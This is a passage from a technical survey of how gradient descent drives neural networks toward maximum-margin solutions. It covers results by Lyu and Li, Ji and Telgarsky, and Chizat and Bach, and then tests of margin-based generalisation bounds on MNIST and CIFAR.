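This cost rises with $\|\beta\|$, so minimising it is the same as minimising $\|\beta\|$, and the hard-margin problem comes back unchanged.

For the convolutional network, the Fourier transform rewrites the signal as a sum of waves and turns each convolution into a multiplication. The coefficient $\hat\beta_d$ of each frequency is then a product of $L$ separate numbers, one per layer, and the total cost is

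$$L\sum_d|\hat\beta_d|^{2/L}.$$

With two layers, this is proportional to the L1 norm of the coefficients, which favours solutions with many zeros. In deeper networks the exponent is below 1, which favours zeros more strongly.

A single training example at $x=(2,1)$ with label $+1$ shows the effect. With two inputs, the Fourier coefficients are their sum and difference divided by $\sqrt2$, here $3/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. The fully connected network approaches the direction of $(0.4,0.2)$. The two-layer convolutional network uses only the sum, where the signal is stronger, and approaches the direction of $(1/3,1/3)$. This happens because each frequency has two weights, each growing at a rate proportional to the other, so the weights for the frequency with the stronger signal grow exponentially faster. The two networks can therefore classify a new input differently. At $(1,-1.5)$, the fully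 connected network predicts positive and the convolutional network predicts negative.

With three or more layers the problem is no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. In the same example, the direction $(1,-1)$, which uses only the difference frequency, is also stationary, although its Euclidean normalised margin is 0.71 instead of 2.12. Training can end there if the starting weights favour that frequency strongly enough.

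These theorems assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. They also use filters as wide as the whole input, whereas practical filters are much narrower, and they cover only a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues noted that with several outputs, the margin of even a two-layer fully connected network should be measured by the nuclear norm of the combined weight matrix (the sum of its singular values), rather than by the Euclidean norm used for a one-layer classifier.

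### A vanishing penalty in nonlinear networks

With ReLU units the network is no longer linear in its inputs, but without bias terms it is still homogeneous in its weights. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, used this to extend the 2003 result of Rosset and colleagues on vanishing penalties. They considered the weights that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{-q_n(\theta)}\big)+\lambda\|\theta\|^r,$$

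where $N$ is the number of training examples, $q_n$ is the margin of example $n$ and $r$ is any fixed positive power. If the network can separate the data, the normalised margin of the minimiser tends to the largest one that the architecture allows as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The same holds for cross-entropy.

The argument for linear classifiers carries over, except that scaling the weights to length $R$ multiplies the normalised margins by $R^L$ instead of $R$. The best margin cannot shrink when the layers get wider, because the extra weights can all be zero.

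This theorem describes the global minimum of a penalised loss. Gradient descent may not find that minimum, and training without a penalty may behave differently. In one simulation, Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 200 examples with 20 inputs each, starting from large weights. Training error reached zero within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the run with $\lambda=0.0005$ had a larger normalised margin and better test accuracy than the run with $\lambda=0$. Few ReLU units had switched on or off in the unpenalised run, which suggests the network was still behaving like a linear model with fixed features.

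### A smoothed margin that never falls

Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow raises the margin of a homogeneous network with no penalty at all. Their theorem has four assumptions:

1. For each input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights (near any setting, it changes at a bounded rate) and obeys a version of the chain rule, even at the kinks of ReLU units. Almost every network in use satisfies this.
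2. The network is homogeneous of some degree $L$.
3. The loss is of exponential type.
4. At some time $t_0$, the total training loss is below a threshold, which is 1 for the exponential loss and $\log2$ for the logistic loss and cross-entropy.

The fourth assumption implies zero training error. Under the exponential loss, it keeps the total below 1, so each example's loss $e^{-q_n}$ is also below 1 and every margin is positive. Zero training error does not imply the assumption, which is strict because it bounds the sum of the losses. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average cross-entropy must be below about 0.000014. In the long CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, it was still about 0.00003 after 4,000 epochs. The theorem does not explain how training gets the loss that low.

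The normalised margin itself can fall for short periods. Lyu and Li therefore studied a smoothed version. For the exponential loss, with total $\mathcal L=\sum_ne^{-q_n}$, it is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The total loss is at least the largest single term, $e^{-q_{\min}}$, and at most $N$ times that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$q_{\min}-\log N\ \le\ \log(1/\mathcal L)\ \le\ q_{\min},$$

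so the smoothed margin lies below the true normalised margin by at most $\log N/\|\theta\|^L$. For 50,000 examples $\log N$ is about 10.8, and the gap closes as the weights grow.

The proof that $\tilde\gamma$ never falls begins with a property of homogeneous functions. Differentiating $q_n(c\theta)=c^Lq_n(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives Euler's identity,

$$\theta\cdot\nabla q_n(\theta)=L\,q_n(\theta).$$

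Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity $\dot\theta=\sum_ne^{-q_n}\nabla q_n$. Write $\rho=\|\theta\|$, and split the velocity into a part of size $v$ along $\theta$, which lengthens the weights, and a part of size $u$ at right angles to it, which turns them. Euler's identity gives

$$\rho v=\theta\cdot\dot\theta=L\sum_ne^{-q_n}q_n\ \ge\ L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L).$$

The inequality holds because every margin is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. The loss is below 1 after time $t_0$, so the right side is positive and the norm of the weights keeps growing.

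Now differentiate the logarithm of $\tilde\gamma$. The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, and $\log\rho$ grows at the rate $v/\rho$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac{Lv}{\rho}\ \ge\ \frac{L\|\dot\theta\|^2}{\rho v}-\frac{Lv}{\rho}.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $v=\theta\cdot\dot\theta/\rho$ is at most $\|\dot\theta\|$. The right side is therefore never negative, which proves the claim. Substituting $\|\dot\theta\|^2=v^2+u^2$ shows how much is left over:

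$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{L\,u^2}{\rho v}.$$

Whenever the weights change direction, the smoothed margin strictly rises.

The normalised margin can rise without the classifier improving. One case is the two-layer network $f(x)=abx$, with one weight per layer, trained on a single example at $x=1$ with label $+1$. The margin is $q=ab$, and with only one example the smoothed and true margins are equal. Gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so the weights become nearly equal as they grow. From $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, the normalised margin $ab/(a^2+b^2)$ starts at 0.01. It reaches 0.098 at about time 220, when $q=10$, and 0.35 at about time $4\times10^{19}$, when $q=50$. Its limit is 0.5. The predicted label for each input stays the same throughout training, and the normalised margin rises only because the two layers become more balanced.

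### Rates and limits

The same inequalities show that the loss must go to zero. Since $\tilde\gamma$ never falls below its value $\tilde\gamma_0$ at time $t_0$, the weights cannot be longer than $(\log(1/\mathcal L)/\tilde\gamma_0)^{1/L}$. Combining this with the lower bound on $\rho v$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac1{\mathcal L}\ \ge\ L^2\,\tilde\gamma_0^{2/L}\Big(\log\frac1{\mathcal L}\Big)^{2-2/L}.$$

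So $1/\mathcal L$ grows without bound, and the weights must too. Lyu and Li also proved a matching bound in the other direction, which fixes both rates up to constant factors:

$$\mathcal L\sim\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}},\qquad\|\theta\|\sim(\log t)^{1/L}.$$

For $L=1$, these rates match those of the linear theory. In deeper networks, the loss falls slightly faster and the weights grow more slowly. Under the formula, the weights of a linear classifier grow by a factor of 4 between times $10^3$ and $10^{12}$, and those of a four-layer network grow by a factor of 1.4.

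The smoothed margin increases and cannot exceed the largest margin the architecture can achieve, so it converges, and the true normalised margin converges to the same value. Every limit point of $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of a KKT point of the network's hard-margin problem. At such a point $\theta=\sum_n\lambda_n\nabla q_n(\theta)$, with non-negative coefficients $\lambda_n$ that are positive only for examples with margin exactly 1. In the linear case $\nabla q_n$ is $y_nx_n$, which gives the familiar conditions for the linear hard-margin problem.

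To see where they come from, let $c=v/\|\dot\theta\|$ be the cosine of the angle between the weights and their velocity. Since $u^2/v^2=1/c^2-1$, the last inequality of the proof becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\ \ge\ L\Big(\frac1{c^2}-1\Big)\frac{d}{dt}\log\rho.$$

The left side has a finite total over all time, but $\log\rho$ grows without bound, so there must be arbitrarily late times when $c$ is close to 1 and the weights point almost exactly along $\sum_ne^{-q_n}\nabla q_n$. This vector is a positive combination of the gradients, and only the examples with nearly the smallest margin contribute noticeably to it. The weights at such times are therefore approximate KKT points, and Lyu and Li showed that each limit direction is approached by a sequence of them.

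For a smooth network, a limit direction $\bar\theta$ that is a KKT point is also the direction of the hard-margin support vector machine that uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at $\bar\theta$, as the features of each input. It therefore gives the best linear classifier for those features, but other weights might supply better features. Lyu and Li noted that gradient descent can miss the globally largest margin, and later work produced explicit counterexamples.

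They proved similar results for gradient descent with finite steps, but only for networks that are twice continuously differentiable in their weights, which excludes ReLU networks. The step size may be a small enough constant or grow roughly in proportion to $1/\mathcal L$.

### From the exponential loss to cross-entropy

For other exponential-type losses, the inverse of the loss function $\ell$ replaces the logarithm:

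$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ell^{-1}(\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L},\qquad\text{which for the logistic loss is}\qquad\frac{-\log(e^{\mathcal L}-1)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

When the loss is small, $e^{\mathcal L}-1$ is almost equal to $\mathcal L$, so the two formulas nearly agree. The numerator becomes positive when the loss falls below $\log 2$, which explains the threshold.

The step that needs care is the lower bound on $\rho v$. Let $m=\ell^{-1}(\mathcal L)$. No example's loss exceeds the total, so every margin is at least $m$. The bound then becomes

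$$\rho v=L\sum_n\big(-\ell'(q_n)\big)\,q_n\ \ge\ L\,\big(-\ell'(m)\big)\,m .$$

It holds if the ratio $-\ell'(q)\,q/\ell(q)$ never falls as $q$ increases from zero. For the exponential loss this ratio is $q$, and Lyu and Li checked that it also rises for the logistic loss. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Multiclass cross-entropy is the logistic loss of the smoothed margin $\tilde q_n$, which combines the gaps between the correct class's score and each of the other scores. Each gap is homogeneous, although $\tilde q_n$ is not, so Euler's identity applies to each gap separately. Every gap is at least $\tilde q_n$, which is enough to recover the same bound. In the limit problem, the correct class's score must exceed every other score by at least 1.

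The theorem thus covers both losses, but its conclusion is weaker than the one for linear classifiers. A linear hard-margin problem has only one KKT point, so both losses must lead to it. The problem for a deep network can have many, and the theorem does not guarantee that cross-entropy and the exponential loss reach the same one from the same starting weights. The two losses update the weights differently while some margins are small, and in a deep network this early phase can affect the final direction, as the starting weights did in the three-layer convolutional example.

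### Margins and robustness on handwritten digits

Lyu and Li tested the theory on MNIST by training a four-layer convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 100 images and no momentum. They trained one version with bias terms in every layer and another with bias terms only in the first layer, which keeps the network homogeneous in its weights.

They divided the margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of $\|\theta\|^L$, and proved that a smoothed version of this normalised margin also never decreases. The layerwise margin stays the same when one layer is scaled up and another is scaled down by the same factor. In the network $f(x)=abx$ it equals 1 throughout, so it does not reflect the increase in the original normalised margin as $|a|$ and $|b|$ become more balanced.

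With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, the networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then kept rising very slowly, to about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs. A second schedule made the learning rate inversely proportional to the current average loss, with a multiplier that rose by 15% after each epoch that lowered the loss. If an epoch did not lower the loss, the multiplier fell by 7% and the epoch restarted. After 10,000 epochs with this schedule, the normalised margin was about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, six to seven times as large as with the fixed rate. The loss fell far below the range of ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the code had to track its logarithm.

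The network with biases in every layer showed the same rise, although the theorem does not cover it. Two versions of a 14-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also showed it.

The homogeneous MNIST network with the loss-based schedule gave these results at five stages:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $0.57\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
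| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | $0.95\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $11.8\times10^{-4}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold while test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, even though larger margins improve the usual guarantees on test error.

Robustness did improve with longer training. Lyu and Li used a standard attack that searches for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean distance, that makes the network misclassify it. They counted the images that withstood every change up to a given size. On the training set, for sizes below about 0.3, the network from each later stage of training did better than the one before. For larger changes, the first four networks kept this order. The fifth, from epoch 10,000, was sometimes no better than the middle ones, but always clearly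 better than the first. On test images, the five networks were almost indistinguishable for changes below about 0.2, but longer training again helped for larger ones.

Robustness increased less than the margin did. The lower bound on an example's distance from the boundary depends on both the margin and how fast the network's output changes with its input, and Lyu and Li suggested that this rate may have changed during training. An attack also gives only an upper bound on the true distance, since a better attack might find a smaller change to the input that crosses the boundary.

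### Does the direction settle down?

Lyu and Li's theorem describes limit points, and a path can have many. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, based on the "Mexican hat" surface, on which the direction of the weights circles forever under gradient flow. If real networks behaved like this, their predictions might never stop changing.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard parts. They assumed that the output is a definable function, which in practice means one built from polynomials and exponentials by arithmetic, composition, maxima and minima. Such functions cannot oscillate endlessly. The assumption allows ReLU, max-pooling and convolutional layers but excludes the Mexican hat function. If the network is also homogeneous and the total loss is below the threshold, the direction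 $\theta/\|\theta\|$ and the normalised margins of all the training examples converge for both the logistic and the exponential loss. The theorem covers two classes, and they expected their tools to extend to cross-entropy with more than two.

The proof measures the length $\zeta$ of the path that the direction traces on the unit sphere. Let $\tilde\gamma_\infty$ be the limit of the smoothed margin. Ji and Telgarsky showed that there is an increasing function $\Psi$ with $\Psi(0)=0$ such that, late in training,

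$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt}\ \le\ -C\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi(\tilde\gamma_\infty-\tilde\gamma)$$

for some constant $C$. Every bit of turning therefore uses up some of the margin's remaining room to grow. Adding up over time, the path after time $t_1$ can be no longer than $C\,\Psi(\tilde\gamma_\infty-\tilde\gamma(t_1))$, and a path of finite length must converge. Existing versions of this argument covered either smooth functions or settings without exponentials, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory to handle ReLU and the logistic loss together. The result includes no rate.

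If the gradients of the outputs also vary smoothly enough, as they do with squared ReLU units but not with ordinary ReLU units, the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction as the weights. Ji and Telgarsky call this alignment. This result completes the theory of fully connected linear networks with one output by proving what Gunasekar and colleagues had assumed. Each weight matrix approaches a matrix of rank one, which responds to a single direction of its input. In the first layer that direction is the maximum-margin direction $\bar u$, and the product of all the layers also converges to $\bar u$.

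Ji and Telgarsky also tracked the normalised margins of all the CIFAR-10 training images in two networks, DenseNet and a version of the convolutional network AlexNet without biases. Their theorem covers the AlexNet version, apart from the use of stochastic gradient steps in training, but not DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections. The margins visibly levelled off in both networks. To reach very small losses, Ji and Telgarsky scaled the step size by one over the loss, much as Lyu and Li had done, so the plots do not show how long convergence takes at ordinary learning rates.

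### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

Training can reach a global maximum of the margin in one kind of nonlinear network. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. A unit whose weights have length $r$ and direction $\omega$ contributes $r^2\phi(\omega,x)$ to the output, where $\phi(\omega,x)$ is the output of a unit with weights $\omega$. The network's output is therefore a linear function of the squared lengths, which add up to the squared norm of all the weights.

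One can then describe the network by how much squared length, or mass, it places on each direction. Write $\nu$ for this distribution of mass. The largest normalised margin is

$$\gamma_1=\max_\nu\ \min_n\ y_n\!\int\phi(\omega,x_n)\,d\nu(\omega)\quad\text{with total mass at most 1.}$$

The margins are linear in $\nu$, so this is a convex problem, and every local maximum is a global one. A function's variation norm is the least mass needed to represent it. Maximising the margin over the weights of an infinitely wide network is therefore the same as maximising it over functions whose variation norm is at most 1.

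Chizat and Bach proved that gradient flow reaches this global maximum for losses with an exponential tail, provided that the initial units cover every direction. In outline, let $p_n$ be the share of example $n$ in the gradient. A unit pointing in direction $\omega$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to

$$g(\omega)=\sum_np_n\,y_n\,\phi(\omega,x_n).$$

When training settles, the directions in use have the largest $g$ of all, which is the optimality condition of the convex problem. If another direction had a larger $g$, units near it would grow faster and eventually outweigh the rest, so training would not have settled. This argument fails if no units start near the better direction. For example, if all the units start with identical weights, they stay identical.

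The theorem assumes that the distribution of directions and the shares $p_n$ converge. Ji and Telgarsky's result does not guarantee this, since infinitely wide networks may not be definable. The theorem also gives no convergence rate and no estimate of how many units are enough, though Chizat and Bach obtained rates in simpler problems, such as training only the lengths of the units with their directions fixed. The full proof requires a smooth $\phi$, as with squared ReLU units. For ordinary ReLU, they proved a partial version under an extra assumption that they considered arguably too strong.

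Ji and Telgarsky proved that a finite network of squared ReLU units comes within $4\varepsilon$ of the global maximum if, at some time during training, every possible direction has a unit within distance $\varepsilon$ and every unit is already within $\varepsilon$ of its final direction. An infinitely wide network can cover every direction, but the number of units a finite network needs to do so grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is in the billions.

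Adding noise makes the optimisation easier to analyse. Wei and colleagues studied infinitely wide two-layer networks with an explicit penalty and added noise by continually re-initialising a tiny fraction of the units. They proved that this form of gradient descent gets close to the global minimum in polynomial time.

Training maximises a different margin if it changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden units at their random starting values. The network is then a linear classifier with fixed random features, and it converges to a kernel support vector machine. With two-dimensional inputs, Chizat and Bach found smooth, curved decision boundaries when they trained only the output layer, and boundaries made of straight pieces when they trained both layers. On data in which only two coordinates carried information about the class, training both layers of a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU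 units gave lower test error than training the output layer alone, because the hidden units could turn towards those two coordinates.

Wei and colleagues proved a gap of this kind for a specific problem. The label depends on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero, and the other $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. A two-layer network at the global minimum of a weakly penalised logistic loss needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. The kernel method that corresponds to training a very wide network close to its starting weights has a constant error rate even with $d^2$ examples.

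Both kinds of solution can appear in a single run. Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network from very large random weights with a small step size. At first the hidden units barely changed direction, and the classifier approached the maximum-margin solution for its initial features. Much later, it moved to the solution with the largest margin in the variation norm.

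## 2017–2026: margin-based generalisation bounds and how they fared in tests

Lyu and Li's theorem concerns margins on the training set. Turning it into an explanation of good predictions on new data, as Schapire and colleagues had attempted for boosting, takes a chain of four claims:

1. Training reaches a large normalised margin.
2. A theorem bounds the test error by a quantity that shrinks as this margin grows.
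3. For networks that people actually train, the bound is small enough to be informative.
4. The margin causes the good predictions and does not merely accompany them.

Theory only partly supports the claim that training maximises the margin. The smoothed margin rises once the loss is very low, but its limit need not be the largest possible margin. Theorems also link margins to test error in deep networks, but experiments have given much less support to the claims that these bounds are informative and that larger margins cause better generalisation.

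### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of the same shape as the one for boosting. Take a network with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$ and $n$ training examples drawn independently from one source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of weights and every threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

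$$\Pr[\text{error}]\ \le\ \text{share with margin}\le\gamma\ +\ \tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, so $\|X\|/n$ is about $B/\sqrt n$ if the inputs have length about $B$. $W$ is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input as a layer, and $\tilde O$ hides a constant and some logarithmic factors. As in the boosting bound, a higher threshold $\gamma$ raises the first term and shrinks the second.

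The remaining quantity, $R$, is the spectral complexity of the network. Write $s_i$ for the spectral norm of $A_i$, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and $\rho_i$ for the corresponding limit for the nonlinear units of that layer, which is 1 for ReLU. Let $b_i$ be the distance of $A_i$ from a reference matrix $M_i$ chosen before training, such as zero or the identity. To get $b_i$, subtract $M_i$ from $A_i$ and add up the lengths of the resulting weight vectors, one for each unit of the layer. Then

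$$R=(\rho_1s_1)\cdots(\rho_Ls_L)\,\Big[\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}.$$

The product limits how fast the output can change with the input. The second factor measures how far the weights are from the reference matrices, relative to the spectral norms.

The proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list, and the distances $b_i$ determine how long the list must be. Each later layer can magnify the resulting error by at most its spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of these norms. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that, for ReLU networks with a given product of spectral norms, the usual measure of complexity is at least proportional to that product, so the product is not an artefact of the proof method.

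Dividing the margins by the norms is essential. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Vaishnavh Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, points out that a bound using the raw margin alone would be false, because larger weights could shrink the bound almost to zero. In the spectral bound with $M_i=0$, scaling up a layer multiplies $R$ and the margins by the same factor, so the factors cancel.

Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked similar in both cases, but after division by $R\|X\|/n$, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easy data set, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the test error was high. The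 weights kept growing during training, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised.

These comparisons mostly change the data or the labels, and harder data could both shrink margins and increase errors without one causing the other. The experiments also gave no sign that a standard penalty on large weights increased the normalised margins. Bartlett and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that stochastic gradient descent finds large margins in standard networks, a gap that Lyu and Li partly filled two years later.

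### A bound in the Frobenius norm

The normalised margin in Lyu and Li's theorem uses a different norm, $\|\theta\|$, whose square is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. (The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) A bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir from 2017 fits this setting better. For a ReLU network without bias terms and inputs no longer than $B$, its main term is of order

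$$\frac{B\sqrt L\,\prod_i\|A_i\|_F}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

Wei and colleagues combined it with their result on vanishing penalties. If the total length of the weights is 1, the product of the $L$ Frobenius norms is at most $L^{-L/2}$, a value it reaches when all the layers have equal norms. Let $\gamma^\star$ be the largest normalised margin that the architecture allows. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the error at the global minimum of the penalised loss is at most of order

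$$\frac{B}{\gamma^\star\,L^{(L-1)/2}\sqrt n},$$

plus smaller terms. Depth seems to help here, since $L^{(L-1)/2}$ grows quickly, but $\gamma^\star$ tends to shrink in deeper networks because the layers must share the same total length. Width does not appear at all. Because $\gamma^\star$ cannot fall when the layers get wider, the bound never gets worse in a wider network.

This bound applies to a global minimum, which gradient descent may not find. The spectral bound has a further problem, because the Frobenius norm of a matrix only loosely constrains its spectral norm. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and a Frobenius norm of 1, the spectral norm can be anything from $1/32$ to 1. It is 1 if the matrix has rank one and $1/32$ if it scales all directions equally. Over four such layers, the product of the spectral norms can vary by a factor of about a million. Training that favours small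 Euclidean norms may therefore leave the spectral complexity much larger than it needs to be.

### What the bounds give for a digit classifier

Take a network with five weight matrices and 1,024 units in each hidden layer, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical image has a length of about 9.4, which makes $\|X\|/n$ about 0.038. Suppose that the weights resemble random Gaussian numbers, scaled so that every layer has a spectral norm of 2, and that almost all training examples have a margin above 10. With $M_i=0$, the product of spectral norms is 32 and the second factor of $R$ is about 4,100. The main term of the spectral bound is then

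$$\frac{0.038\times32\times4{,}100}{10}\approx500,$$

even without the factor $\ln W$, which is about 7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous: it rules nothing out. If nothing else changed, the network would need about 15 billion images to bring this term down to 1.

The Frobenius bound does better, but not by enough. Lyu and Li measured margins divided by the product of the layers' norms in a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST. Their measurements give these values for the main term, with $B=9$ and all constants left out:

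| Epochs | Normalised margin | Main term of the bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $0.57\times10^{-4}$ | 1,290 | 0.7% |
| 107 | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 570 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | $11.8\times10^{-4}$ | 62 | 0.9% |

These figures understate the bound because they use the Frobenius norm of each convolutional layer's filter instead of its full weight matrix. The layer applies the same filter at many positions, and the matrix repeats the filter for each one, so the matrix has a larger norm. Even with the smaller norm, the bound is thousands of times too large at the end of training, and its steady fall does not match the test error.

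Some bounds for deep networks give informative numbers. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) point out in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that these bounds usually apply to an altered network, such as one with compressed weights or with random noise added to its weights. Extending such a guarantee to the original network is difficult.

### Margin distributions as predictors

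A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy, from margins on the training set. They used approximate distances to the decision boundary instead of raw score differences. If $f_i$ is the score of the correct class and $f_j$ the highest score of any other class, the approximate distance is

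$$\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|}.$$

This would be the exact distance if the scores were linear in $x$. They computed it at the input and at three hidden layers, treating the signals at each hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network. They divided each distance by the overall spread of the signals at that layer to cancel changes of scale. They summarised the distribution at each of the four layers with five numbers, including the median and quartiles, and predicted the gap using a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

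| Networks | Number | Fit (adjusted $R^2$) | Fit on held-out networks ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32-layer residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

For the nine-layer networks, the same kind of regression on the spectrally normalised margins of Bartlett and colleagues had an adjusted $R^2$ of about 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. A single layer was sometimes enough, with the best one giving 0.95 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.44 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10.

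This is good evidence that margins carry information about test accuracy. It supports the chain of four claims less directly, because the predictor combines distances at several layers, whereas gradient descent is known to increase one normalised margin at the output. The predictor's coefficients also come from networks whose generalisation gaps were already known. The pool of nine-layer networks included some trained with 20% wrong labels and others penalised too strongly to fit the training data well. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), a group that included several of the same researchers, later acknowledged in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that the differences in training error could have produced misleading correlations.

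### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data should lower both the test error and a useful bound on it. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent on one image at a time, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule fixes the margin, so mainly the norms can vary.

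The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least like $n^{0.4}$. The spectral bound and a closely related bound have these quantities in the numerator and only $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, so both bounds grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error by more than two thirds and increase the bounds more than sixfold.

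The normalised margin therefore shrank in these runs as the predictions improved. The effect depends on the training method, because the bounds behaved better with larger batches of images. A larger threshold $\gamma$ did not remove the effect.

### Where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the method of proof behind nearly all of these bounds. Such a proof shows that, for all but a small fraction $\delta$ of training sets, the training error is close to the test error for every classifier in a given set. A smaller set of classifiers gives a better bound, so the implicit bias of gradient descent looked promising because it would let a proof leave out every classifier that training never reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the bound can still fail completely when the set contains only the classifiers that training produces on typical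 data, which is the smallest set this approach allows.

Their first example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so it always reveals the label. The noise $r$ consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$, which makes its squared length about 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step that increases all the margins gives the weights

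$$w_{\text{signal}}=2nu,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_i y_i r_i .$$

On a new example, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the margin, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D=1{,}024\,n$, this standard deviation is 1, and the classifier makes about three errors in 100,000. On a training example, the weights also include that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the margin, for a total of about 36.

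If we now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the noise contributes $-32$ instead of $32$, the margins become about $-28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound therefore cannot exclude all such sets as untypical. It has to cover a classifier with almost no test error and 100% error on a typical data set, so the smallest upper bound it can give on the gap is close to 1.

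The usual margin bound for linear classifiers, $B\|w\|/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, fails in the same way. The inputs have length $B \approx 5.7$, the weights have length $\|w\| = 6\sqrt n$ and the training margin $\gamma$ is about 36, so the bound is about 0.94 for every $n$, even before including constant factors.

The first example uses only one step of gradient descent and needs far more noise coordinates than training examples. The second example is closer to practice. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learns to separate them by minimising cross-entropy. As the number of training points $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved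 points, although they follow the same distribution as ordinary data. The decision boundary was accurate almost everywhere but had small dents around the training points.

The result covers proofs that bound the gap in both directions, including the usual PAC-Bayesian bounds (bounds for networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution). It leaves open whether a one-sided argument or a different technique could succeed, and whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit penalty on the weights. The result is about what one can prove from margins and norms, so margins may still affect test error.

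### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2019. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, with three values for each, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They trained every network until the cross-entropy was about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not distort the comparison. For each of about 40 measures, they calculated a rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 if the measure and the gap rank the networks in the same order and $-1$ if the orders are reversed.

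| Measure | All networks | Depth only | Learning rate only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms / margin | −0.57 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
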